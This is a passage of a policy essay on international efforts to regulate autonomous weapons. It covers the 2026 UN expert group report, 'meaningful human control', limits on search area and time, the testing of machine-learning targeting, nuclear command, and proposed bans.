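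The order matters more if "judgement" and "control" mean different things. Pakistan had distinguished between them in 2025, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21. On Pakistan's account, judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Control means being able to act on that decision, for example by stopping an attack. Supporters of the old word order feared that the new one would let a machine exercise control. The phrase can be read that way, but the reading is strained if the surrounding text assigns control to people.

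In the compromise, states that wanted human control kept the word "control", and the military powers avoided any suggestion of continuous supervision. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated its understanding of the phrase a few hours before the group adopted the report. It said the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and does not require constant, direct human control.

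### Limits without numbers

The drafts also listed practical measures for keeping human control. The group had already agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of target, the duration and the scope of operations with these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The table shows what probably happened to each measure.

| Measure | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
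|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Limit them, and use the weapons only against "military objects" | Limit probably kept, restriction to military objects removed |
| Duration | Limit it | Probably kept |
| Area | Limit it to a "defined perimeter" | Probably kept |
| Number of engagements | Limit it | Removed |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change without human intervention | Removed or weakened |
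| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Probably kept |

The last column relies mainly on 한겨레21's comparison of the June 2026 draft with the published report. The deletions it lists include the limit on engagements and the clause that stopped a weapon from changing its own mission without a person's approval, but not the limits on target type, time or area, or the measure on deactivation. However, Türkiye was still giving its interpretation of a sub-paragraph on mission parameters on the last day, so some version of the mission clause may have survived.

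The remaining measures probably only advise states. The December draft already used "should". At the final session, Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The Red Cross wanted every measure to be required, while Canada denied that they were cumulative obligations. Türkiye later named six paragraphs that used "must". The paragraph with the control measures was not among them, but Türkiye did not present its list as complete. The verb matters little for now because the report binds nobody, but a future treaty might use the same one.

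Even if the measures were mandatory, they would leave a gap because, as the Red Cross pointed out, they set no maximum area or time. An army that let a weapon search for targets across a whole province for a week would technically have limited both. The measures resemble the rule for bombers proposed in the 1934 U.S. Naval Institute article, but without a specified distance.

The restriction to military objects was more definite. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restore it by limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time a weapon finds it. A tank is much less likely to switch to civilian use.

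### One munition, two missions

Suppose an army has a loitering munition, a weapon that circles and waits for a target. Like the Harpy, it can recognise radar signals, but it can also recognise vehicles. On one mission the munition searches 2 square kilometres for 20 minutes for an air-defence radar. On another it searches 400 square kilometres for ten hours for military vehicles. The second area is 200 times as large and the search lasts 30 times as long, so area multiplied by time is 6,000 times as great.

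Under the standard, the radar mission looks fairly easy to approve. The commander can study recent pictures of the whole area, check that no airport radar is operating there, and expect little to change in 20 minutes.

The commander of the vehicle mission cannot know who will drive through the area that evening. At 100 kilometres an hour, with a view half a kilometre wide, the munition can scan 500 square kilometres in ten hours. If there is one civilian vehicle per square kilometre, it will examine about 500 of them. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military one, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one mistake is then

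1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39%,

unless the munition finds a real target first. That would be hard to defend over farmland. Over an empty desert the same mission might endanger no civilians at all, and the standard allows a commander to take this into account.

But the answer depends on figures that only the attacker has. A commander who believes the software makes one error in 100,000 will put the risk at about half a per cent and may sincerely call the mission well controlled. Other governments could not easily show that this was wrong, even after the munition had hit a civilian truck, because a single error could occur at that rate or a higher one.

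Suppose a treaty instead caps each flight at 10 square kilometres and one hour. The radar mission would be legal and the vehicle mission would not, and anyone with the flight data would reach the same answer. However, the cap would forbid the vehicle mission even over the empty desert, and it would rule out the Harpy's long wait for a radar. It would also allow the radar mission when the radar stands beside a crowded hospital.

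An army could also get round the cap by dividing the search among many flights. Four hundred flights, each covering 10 square kilometres for an hour, would search the same 400 square kilometres for the same ten hours. The cap would still have improved control if an officer looked at fresh pictures before each launch, but it would have achieved very little if a computer launched the flights on a schedule. The abandoned limit on engagements would not have helped here, because a loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack. It would have mattered more for a reusable drone with several missiles.

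Duration is the easiest of these limits for an enemy to check. Radar may show how long a drone has been flying, and experts can estimate its endurance from the battery or fuel tank in the wreckage, much as they estimated the range of cruise missiles. The area and the target list exist only in software, where an enemy can't observe them. However, a long flight is not a violation if a pilot is choosing the targets.

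States could combine the two approaches by setting a time limit and applying the standard to every mission within it. Commanders would then have to consider the hospital as well as the time limit. The desert mission would still be illegal, which may be acceptable if such missions are rare.

### Arguments over leaving it vague

Vague wording makes agreement easier. More than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). So many states would probably not have accepted a text with maximum areas and times. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, say that an agreement would have limited effect without the large military powers. The United States would not accept even the words "human control", so it is very unlikely that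 it would have accepted a cap of ten square kilometres.

A standard can also fit very different situations. One proposal at the final session would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that nobody could intervene meaningfully in the few seconds that air defences may have. A time limit strict enough to restrain a drone hunting for vehicles would also be too short for a ship's gun that has to stay ready all night.

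Vagueness may also make careful states more careful, because a government unsure where the limit lies has a reason to stay well away from it. Britain's Brimstone missile could originally search an area and choose its own target. That mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modified version that let the crew pick the target with a laser. No treaty required the change. But these were operational rules, so the case is better evidence that some armed forces are cautious than that vague law causes their caution.

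In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that legal uncertainty can make people either too careful or not careful enough, depending partly on how likely they are to be punished. A government with independent courts and a critical press has more to fear from misjudging a vague standard than one without them, so vague wording could restrain the states that least need restraint.

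The main objection is that each state judges its own compliance. The Pentagon decides both what level of human judgement is appropriate and whether its weapons allow it. Varella gives an example from early 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI models to the Pentagon. The contract reportedly bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The directive requires appropriate human judgement rather than human control, so the clause may restrict very little unless another rule applies.

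The word "human" can also be read broadly. Cox describes C-RAM, a gun that can automatically shoot down incoming rockets and shells. He argues that the gun applies the judgement of the engineers who programmed it, so that humans "truly make the targeting decision". If so, almost any programmed weapon is under human control. Cox concludes that the phrase is too imprecise to serve as a limit.

An adversary also cannot observe whether an army is following a vague standard. Two armies could both follow it honestly and still suspect each other of cheating, since each sees the other's strikes but not the deliberation behind them. This is worse than the false readings in the numerical illustration about shared limits on a weapon, because even perfect observation of the strikes would not show whether either army had complied.

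### Approval in name only

A simpler rule would require a person to approve every attack. It leaves no details to settle, but people can comply with it without exercising much judgement.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without one. In actual combat, during the Iraq war of 2003, the crew of an American Patriot battery accepted their system's classification of a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile and shot the jet down, killing both airmen.

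The best-known recent allegation concerns Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. The magazine reported that this time was mainly for checking that the target was a man, even though the army knew the program was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders cannot easily test what the officers said because they were anonymous, but their accounts are consistent with the experimental evidence on people who rely on a mostly accurate machine.

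This evidence supports the original reason for the word "meaningful", since a 20-second approval would satisfy a rule that required only approval. But a standard of meaningful control works no better than such a rule if nobody checks how officers reach their decisions. An army's own investigators could check this using records of what officers saw and for how long, though few armies would show such records to an enemy.

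### Strict control unless states agree otherwise

In 2021 the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed a compromise between a single fixed rule and a case-by-case standard. They adapted a scale of control from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
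3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person watches and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement after planning or launch.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, with conditions on the mission, the place and the weapon's behaviour. For example, level 4 might be acceptable for a weapon that only defends against incoming objects, which would cover the normal use of Phalanx. Level 3 might be enough where planners had already chosen the targets, or at sea and in deserts where there are no civilians. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour would be reasons for stricter control.

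Amoroso and Tamburrini consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful control, unless the area and time are so narrow that people can reliably trace the targeting decisions to a human. The vehicle mission clearly fails this test. The radar mission might pass, but "so narrow" is a standard, and states would have to decide whether 2 square kilometres and 20 minutes are narrow enough.

The proposal's main strength is that strict control applies wherever states have not agreed otherwise. Under the GGE's text, each army is free to choose its own number where none is given. The proposal's weakness is that the exceptions depend on agreement among governments that could not keep even an unquantified limit on engagements. One state could block an exception for a defence that many navies already use, so those navies would probably refuse the default until they saw the full list of exceptions. Even the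 default would allow nominal approval, since an officer who picks from a program's suggestions in 20 seconds has formally exercised control at level 2.

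## Unpredictability as a ground for banning weapons that use machine learning

To judge an attack, an officer needs a fair idea of what the weapon will do after launch. Machine learning makes that harder to predict. Engineers give a computer many labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program's answers mostly match the labels. Nobody chooses the individual weights or can reliably tell from them how the program will classify a picture that wasn't among the examples.

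The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable. The first recommendation of its 2021 position, reprinted in ICRC (2022), covered weapons designed or used so that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". ICRC (2026), a later position paper, applies the ban to weapons whose "functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". Adding "functioning" widens the ban to weapons whose inner workings are obscure. Changing "and" to "or" narrows it if read strictly, because a weapon would then have to fail all three tests instead of any one. The Red Cross probably did not intend to narrow the ban, but a government defending its own weapon could rely on the strict reading.

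In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons because of their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans microbes and toxins held for hostile purposes, so applying it doesn't require measuring how unpredictable a weapon is. The Red Cross proposal instead defines the banned weapons by their unpredictability.

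### What the Geneva text kept

Drafts from the GGE on LAWS contained a narrower clause. The December 2025 draft prohibits using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The clause therefore does not rule out a weapon whose inner workings nobody understands, as long as its users can anticipate and limit its effects. It also applies only to use, so it would not stop a state from building a weapon that fails this test. Because the test depends on the circumstances, the same weapon might be lawful at sea and unlawful in a town.

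In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC asked governments to keep this clause, by then paragraph 32, and paragraph 39(c), which required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It proposed two additions, but neither was a separate ban on unpredictable weapons. However, ICRC (2026), an advocacy paper from the same month, still lists unpredictable weapons among those that states should prohibit, and a Red Cross official named Gisel called that ban essential, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

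Paragraph 32 very probably survived. It is among the six paragraphs with "must" that Türkiye named, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. On 3 September, In den Bosch had acknowledged that some delegations did not accept the terms in paragraph 39(c) as agreed concepts of IHL or share an interpretation of them, according to the United Nations transcript. He tried to keep the terms by explaining them in the text, but Human Rights Watch found that the final version no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch later told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the report still requires that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "can be understood".

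States could restore the deleted words when they draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. But they have agreed to draft it "by consensus" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), so any government that objected in September can object again.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

The delegations had reason to complain about the terms, because people mean several things when they call a weapon predictable. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), Arthur Holland Michel's report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, separates these meanings, including whether the weapon performs as well in use as it did in tests, whether people understand why it acts as it does, and whether anyone can foresee the surroundings it will meet. For example, a drone that maps the inside of damaged buildings may work perfectly, but an operator who does not know the layout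 of the rooms cannot predict which way it will turn.

More recent work draws finer distinctions. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, treats explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as separate aspects of transparency. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) distinguishes a system's opacity from its ability to adapt and from drift, a change in performance after deployment.

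The table applies Holland Michel's distinctions to two old weapons and one new one.

| Weapon | Performs as tested? | Do people understand why it acts? | Can they foresee its surroundings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine in a field | Usually | Yes | No |
| Acoustic torpedo (1943) | Often not | Yes | Partly |
| Image-recognition drone over a familiar test range | Usually | Partly | Yes |
| The same drone over a foreign city | Unknown | Partly | No |

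A ban on weapons whose workings nobody understands would not cover landmines, which have a simple mechanism, even though governments banned them largely because nobody knows who will step on them. It might cover a drone that uses machine learning even at a test range, where the drone is fairly safe.

People often rely on things they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain. Understanding a weapon matters mainly because it helps people guess where the weapon will stop performing well. In a 2016 experiment, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a program on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 students 10 of its answers, 8 of them correct, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw which parts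 of each picture the program had used, only 3 trusted it.

### When the world differs from the training pictures

The husky program failed for a common reason. Training teaches a program to use any feature that separates the categories in the training pictures, including features that are there by accident. If those features change, accuracy can fall sharply even though the software is the same.

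The best-known military figures are for Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in images. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly about 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, and that Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in snow. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental program that had learned to find a missile in images that one sensor took at a slant. Given images from a different sensor looking almost straight down, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence rating was about 90 per cent. These numbers come from officials talking to journalists, not from published tests.

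In *WILDS* (2021), Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained models to classify what satellite images showed, with military facilities among the categories. On images taken several years after the training pictures, accuracy fell from about 60 to 53 per cent overall, and it was only 32 per cent in Africa. Later models reached roughly 70 per cent overall but still scored below 50 per cent in their worst region. A system with a respectable average can therefore still be wrong more often than right in a particular region.

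Image recognition has improved a lot since these tests, and a model trained on snow may do well in snow. But an enemy has an incentive to create unfamiliar conditions, with camouflage, decoys or a car roof bolted to a tank. UNIDIR (2025) still lists poor and biased data among the causes of unpredictable outcomes in military AI. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* warns that, for similar reasons, systems that behave predictably in simulation can surprise their users in the field.

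### How much testing is enough

Suppose a drone's software examines 300 vehicles in a test and makes no mistakes. Its true error rate p could still be above zero. If each trial is independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1 per cent, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5 per cent. A higher error rate would make a clean record even less likely. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is no more than about 1 per cent. The general shortcut is that n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n.

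A bound of 1 per cent is weak for a weapon that searches for targets. The loitering munition in the earlier example examined about 500 civilian vehicles on its long mission. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. At 1 in 10,000, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, but the army would need about 30,000 trials without an error to establish that bound. At 100 trials a day, this would take 300 days. A single error would raise the number of trials needed to about 47,000.

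All of this assumes that the battlefield resembles the test. Thirty thousand pictures of the same ten trucks on the same sunny range are not 30,000 independent trials. Suppose the software really does make one error in 10,000 under the tested conditions but one in ten in snow, which the test left out. If 5 per cent of the vehicles it meets are in snow, the overall error rate is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0051,

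about 50 times the tested rate. More trials on the sunny range would not reveal this.

Simulation can provide many test flights cheaply, and the December draft recommended "realistic simulations" as part of testing. But every simulated flight depends on the assumptions of the people who built the simulator, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) cautioned the GGE against relying on simulation.

Networks like the one Sari describes in EJIL: Talk! add another difficulty, because their parts can combine in many ways. With 10 sensors, 5 recognition programs and 8 launchers there are 400 combinations, and testing each one only 300 times would take 120,000 trials. Engineers would test the parts separately and hope that they behave the same way together.

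### Where to put the threshold

Zero is a natural limit for a weapon's error rate, but no weapon achieves it, and no finite test could prove that one had. The only reason to choose one error in 10,000 over one in 9,000 is that it is a round number. The 95 per cent confidence level is also a convention. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 46,000 trials without an error.

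Negotiators would also have to choose whether to measure the error rate per vehicle examined or per mission. If a munition examines 500 vehicles on each mission, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per vehicle becomes about 1 in 20 per mission. Both figures would be accurate, so a manufacturer could quote the lower one without lying.

The least arbitrary threshold is probably that a machine must do at least as well as a soldier at the same task. Maven would have failed that test, with 60 per cent against the soldiers' 84. But the soldiers' score depends on which soldiers take part, how tired they are and how long they have to look. A machine could also match their average while making errors that no person would make, such as mistaking an ambulance for a missile launcher because of its outline.

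Governments faced a similar choice during the cluster munition talks, when some of them wanted to exempt weapons with a failure rate of 1 per cent or less. After the M85's record in Lebanon, the final treaty relied on physical features instead. A numerical limit can be arbitrary, as the five-kiloton one was, but inspectors must be able to measure what it limits, and they cannot measure how often software will mistake a bus for a tank in a future war.

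### Soldiers, shells and existing law

Soldiers are unpredictable too. They panic, misread maps and sometimes murder prisoners, and nobody can fully explain a person's decisions either. Artillery shells also scatter. If a machine made fewer mistakes than the soldiers it replaced, banning it because its decisions are hard to explain could lead to more civilian deaths.

Artillery is the weaker comparison because gunners know the pattern in which shells fall, even though they do not know where a given shell will land. If half the shells land within 100 metres of the aiming point and the errors follow the usual bell curve in every direction, about 94 per cent land within 200 metres and 99.8 per cent within 300. Recognition errors have no such pattern. The drone may fly accurately to the wrong vehicle anywhere in its search area, which is one reason for limiting that area.

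The comparison with soldiers is harder to answer. Soldiers' mistakes vary from one person to the next, while a thousand drones with identical software may all make the same mistake at once. Armies can also question soldiers and punish them for crimes. But soldiers sometimes also fail together, after a false rumour or a criminal order. If armies could show that a weapon made fewer errors than soldiers in real fighting, the case for banning it as unpredictable would be weak, though the testing arithmetic makes this hard to show in advance.

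Another objection is that the law already forbids what the proposal would ban. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects attackers cannot limit as the Protocol requires. The Red Cross itself described paragraphs 32 and 39(c) as implementing the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Türkiye said that paragraph 32 binds each state only as far as its existing obligations do. Since Türkiye is not a party to the Protocol, the clause may add nothing to its duties.

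The objection is much stronger against paragraph 32 than against the Red Cross's full proposal. The Protocol concerns effects and does not require anyone to explain how a weapon recognises a target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites Article 57 to argue that the law already requires attackers to be able to predict and explain a weapon's choices. That article requires them to do everything feasible to verify targets and to take precautions against civilian harm, but does not mention explanation. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. A rule requiring explanation would settle that question, but in September governments deleted the wording closest to such a rule.

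Even a clear legal test would leave developers and their governments to judge their own systems. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the GGE's report requires states to share source code or training data, and without them outsiders cannot easily repeat a test. A government could assign the testing to people who do not answer to the developers. The United States has such an office in the Pentagon, but in May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut it from 94 people to 46. Independent testing would still reassure a country's own commanders more than its enemies.

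### No learning in the field

The clearest version of the idea would ban weapons that change their own targeting by learning after deployment. It would cover any such learning, so it would not need to specify an error rate. There is also a good practical reason for the ban, since test results apply only to the software that engineers tested, and a weapon that changes its targeting in flight is no longer running that software.

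A system that learns from whatever data it encounters is risky. In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of release because users had taught it to post racist messages. A weapon that kept learning in use would learn partly from the enemy, who could feed it misleading examples. Commanders therefore have their own reasons to avoid such weapons, which should make a ban easier to accept. China's 2018 list of unacceptable features of autonomous weapons already included learning that exceeds human expectations.

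The ban would cover fewer weapons than its supporters might hope. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that machine-learning systems can adapt in real time and find opportunities their designers did not foresee. As evidence, he links to a 2019 experiment in which simulated hide-and-seek players discovered unexpected tricks. But the players discovered these tricks during training, over many millions of games. Engineers normally fix a model's weights before they deploy it, so the ban would not cover most current weapons, including ones that fail badly in snow.

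Such a ban might also cover tracking programs that nobody meant to ban. Many of these programs update their picture of a target as it moves. In a widely copied method published in 2010, David Bolme and colleagues blend each new video frame into the stored picture with a weight of one eighth. After five frames, or about a sixth of a second of ordinary video, the original picture counts for only about half. This is literally learning, and a drone that finishes an attack after jamming may depend on something like it. A workable ban would have to allow a weapon to learn how one chosen truck looks from behind while forbidding it to learn a new kind of target. These two kinds of learning are hard to separate if the tracker gradually switches to a different truck.

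The GGE's December clause against "significantly" modifying a mission without human intervention mentioned "real-time machine learning" only as a way of changing the mission parameters. A drone ordered to attack tanks could keep revising how it identifies them without changing those orders. In an online consultation in January, observers raised concerns about the word "significantly" and about continuous updates, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). By September In den Bosch was using "material" for such changes throughout the text because he thought "substantially" too ambiguous, though "material" also leaves room for argument. Türkiye understood the clause to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person had authorised, including for navigation and self-protection.

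An army could evade even a strict ban on weapons that learn in the field by retraining them between missions. Drones would send their footage to a base, a computer would retrain the model overnight, and a technician would load the new version in the morning. The drones' targeting would then change every day. Footage for such training already exists. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of drone video since 2022.

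The December draft called for a legal review of modifications with a "significant impact" on targeting, and Stop Killer Robots wanted that qualifier removed so that more updates would need a review. An army that updated its model every week would have to run more than 4,000 trials a day to repeat the full 30,000 for each review. It would probably run a sample of the trials and assume that the model would pass the rest. That may be reasonable after a small change, but engineers cannot always tell in advance which changes are small.

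Verification would be difficult as well. An enemy watching a drone attack a new kind of vehicle could not tell whether the drone had learned to do so, received an update or had the instruction from the start. Inspectors with access to the drone could record a digital fingerprint of its model file, a short code that changes if any weight changes, before a mission and check it against the file if the drone returned. But a matching fingerprint would not rule out all adaptation, because a program with fixed weights can keep a record of what it has encountered and use it in later decisions, much as a chatbot uses the earlier part of a conversation.

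During a war, investigators would mostly have wreckage to examine. If they found two unexploded drones from the same batch with different model weights, the weights in at least one must have changed, but they might not be able to tell from the files alone whether that happened in flight or a technician changed them beforehand.

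## Lines proposed for military AI, tested one by one

A ban on learning in the field can be stated in one sentence, but an enemy could hardly check whether it was being followed. Governments, campaigners and AI companies have suggested other short limits on AI. Each of these proposals lacks at least one of the qualities that "no gas" combined: simplicity, visibility, all-or-nothing scope and a natural stopping place.

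### Humans decide on nuclear use

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not legally binding. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, but Russia had not joined them.

This limit is simple and covers nuclear weapons of any yield. It also has a natural stopping place, because in the United States only the president can order a nuclear attack, and handing that power to a computer would be an abrupt change.

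Governments can make the promise easily, because leaders rarely want to give that decision away. The Soviet Union had an unusually good reason to do so, since it feared a first strike that would kill its leaders before they could respond. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes how Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system for retaliation but instead chose Perimeter, which left the last step to officers in a bunker. The outside world learned about Perimeter only after the Cold War, so a fully automatic version could probably have stayed secret too.

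In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against. Besides decisions to attack, the resolution covered the systems that collect warnings and pass on orders, where armed forces see uses for AI. The votes against it therefore do not mean that the two countries want machines to order nuclear attacks.

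Those systems are the main difficulty with the promise. A president might have less than ten minutes to respond to incoming missiles, and would know of them only through sensors and the programs that interpret the data. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, that the warning system never misses one, and that it gives a false alarm one day in 100,000. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

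0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

The United States therefore checks a satellite warning against a second kind of sensor, such as radar. If the radar is just as reliable and its errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 10 billion days, so a double alarm is almost certainly real. But suppose that one AI program interprets both sets of data, and that one in ten of its false alarms from the satellite also appears in its reading of the radar. False double alarms would then come once in a million days, as often as real attacks. A human would still make the decision, but an attack would seem almost certain to the president when the chance that it was real was only 50%.

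In September 1983 Soviet satellites signaled the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he did not expect a real attack to start with so few. A program that gave him only a verdict and a confidence score would not have shown him the number of missiles.

The 2022 promise partly addresses this problem, because it covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision. But someone has to judge which actions are critical, so it is less simple than the narrower promise made in Lima.

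### No autonomous weapons against people

The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked for a treaty that would include this ban, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

A Red Cross expert quoted by JURIST made a moral argument, that these weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The ICRC also makes a legal one, that attacks on people are especially hard to keep lawful because a person's status can change just before a strike. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands gains protection at once, as does one too badly wounded to fight, and the software would have to detect the change. ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's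 *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) argues that the people with the fewest means to make such weapons, or to defend themselves against them, will suffer most. The use of gas in Ethiopia and Kurdistan makes that fear reasonable.

One objection is that destroying a crewed vehicle will probably kill some of the people inside. A tank, for example, usually has a crew of three or four. Supporters answer that the ban depends on what the weapon is designed to detect, which in this case is tanks rather than people. This makes the line workable but weakens the moral argument, since the crew also die because a sensor matched some data. The legal argument explains the distinction better, because a tank remains a military object from one minute to the next, although a crew trying to surrender from inside one could still be killed.

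The distinction between people and objects is harder to apply when a target involves both. If a drone may attack trucks, it will also kill soldiers standing beside them, and the ban would permit that as long as existing law does. An army could also program its drones to look for rifles or motorcycles, and those drones would kill whoever was carrying or riding one. The ban would therefore have to cover things that people hold, wear or ride, and it would start to need a list of them.

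Some armies also want to defend bases and borders automatically. In 2010 South Korea tested a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, that can detect people near the border with the North, though officials said a soldier had to approve any shot. The argument from self-defence is weaker here than for missiles. An attacker running at five metres a second needs 100 seconds to cover 500 metres, which normally gives a guard time to look at a screen and decide. The argument is stronger when many attackers come at once or jamming cuts the guard's connection to the gun.

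The ban would be slightly easier to check than most limits on autonomy. Ukrainian experts found a list of target types in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, and a similar list with "person" on it would look like a breach. But a careful army might train its drones to recognise people in order to avoid hitting them. Investigators would have to work out what the program did after it detected a person, which they couldn't do if the code were encrypted.

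ICRC (2026), a working paper from late August, asked the GGE to add the ban to its text, but the report adopted a week later does not contain it. The most likely reason is that the group mostly restated existing law, which lets armies attack enemy soldiers. A special rule for attacking them with autonomous weapons would have been new, and any one government could block it. The December 2025 draft came fairly close to the ban by limiting these weapons to "military objects", which do not include soldiers, but the group deleted that restriction.

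Supporters are still pressing for the ban. On 3 December 2026, ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for states to revisit it urgently. They could do so when they draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Russia's opposition had already weakened the decision to draft one.

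The ICRC argues that acting early works, as it did with blinding lasers. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because few armies depended on blinding lasers in 1995. Russia and Ukraine, by contrast, are both testing drones that choose their own targets, and infantry are among the main targets of drones along their front line.

### No autonomous weapons at all

The rule "no autonomous weapons" is as short as "no gas", and it doesn't have to distinguish between soldiers and tanks as targets. Guterres had earlier called for such a global ban, JURIST reports. But Red Cross official Gisel stressed that the organization wanted to prohibit only unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor.

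A total ban on autonomous weapons would cover weapons that navies have relied on for decades. Paul Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire automatically under human supervision. The ICRC notes that anti-missile defences on warships generally operate in controlled environments against clearly defined military objects, so they cause little of the harm campaigners worry about.

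Crews could keep these weapons and approve each shot, but they would often be too slow. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying just above the waves at 280 metres a second. The crew has about 90 seconds before impact. If the ship's last defence is a gun with an effective range of 1.5 kilometres, the missile is in range for little more than five seconds. A missile flying at 900 metres a second would arrive 28 seconds after the radar detected it and be in range for less than two seconds. An officer could approve the engagement while the missile was still far away, but would have no time to consider each one if several arrived from different directions.

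The GGE's definition depends on what a weapon can do, so it would not be enough for navies to stop using the automatic mode. They would have to remove it from the software, and rivals could not tell from outside whether they had.

Most supporters would therefore accept an exemption. A 2015 open letter from AI researchers, published by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban only on "offensive" autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. This wording would exempt the ship's gun, but governments seldom describe their own weapons as offensive. For example, a swarm of drones sent to destroy enemy missile launchers before they fire could count as defence.

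An exemption for weapons that attack only targets with nobody on board would be clearer, because its limit depends on a fact about the target. It would cover defence against missiles, shells and drones, where people are most likely to react too slowly. It would also be stricter than the Red Cross's proposal, since it would forbid autonomous attacks on crewed tanks. Armies that want to stop tank columns when jamming has cut their radio links would probably reject it. Phalanx would still be a problem, since it can also hit crewed aircraft.

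### Limits set by AI companies

Companies can refuse to let customers use their AI models in certain weapons. In February 2026 this led to an open dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop these conditions, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, and the company sued.

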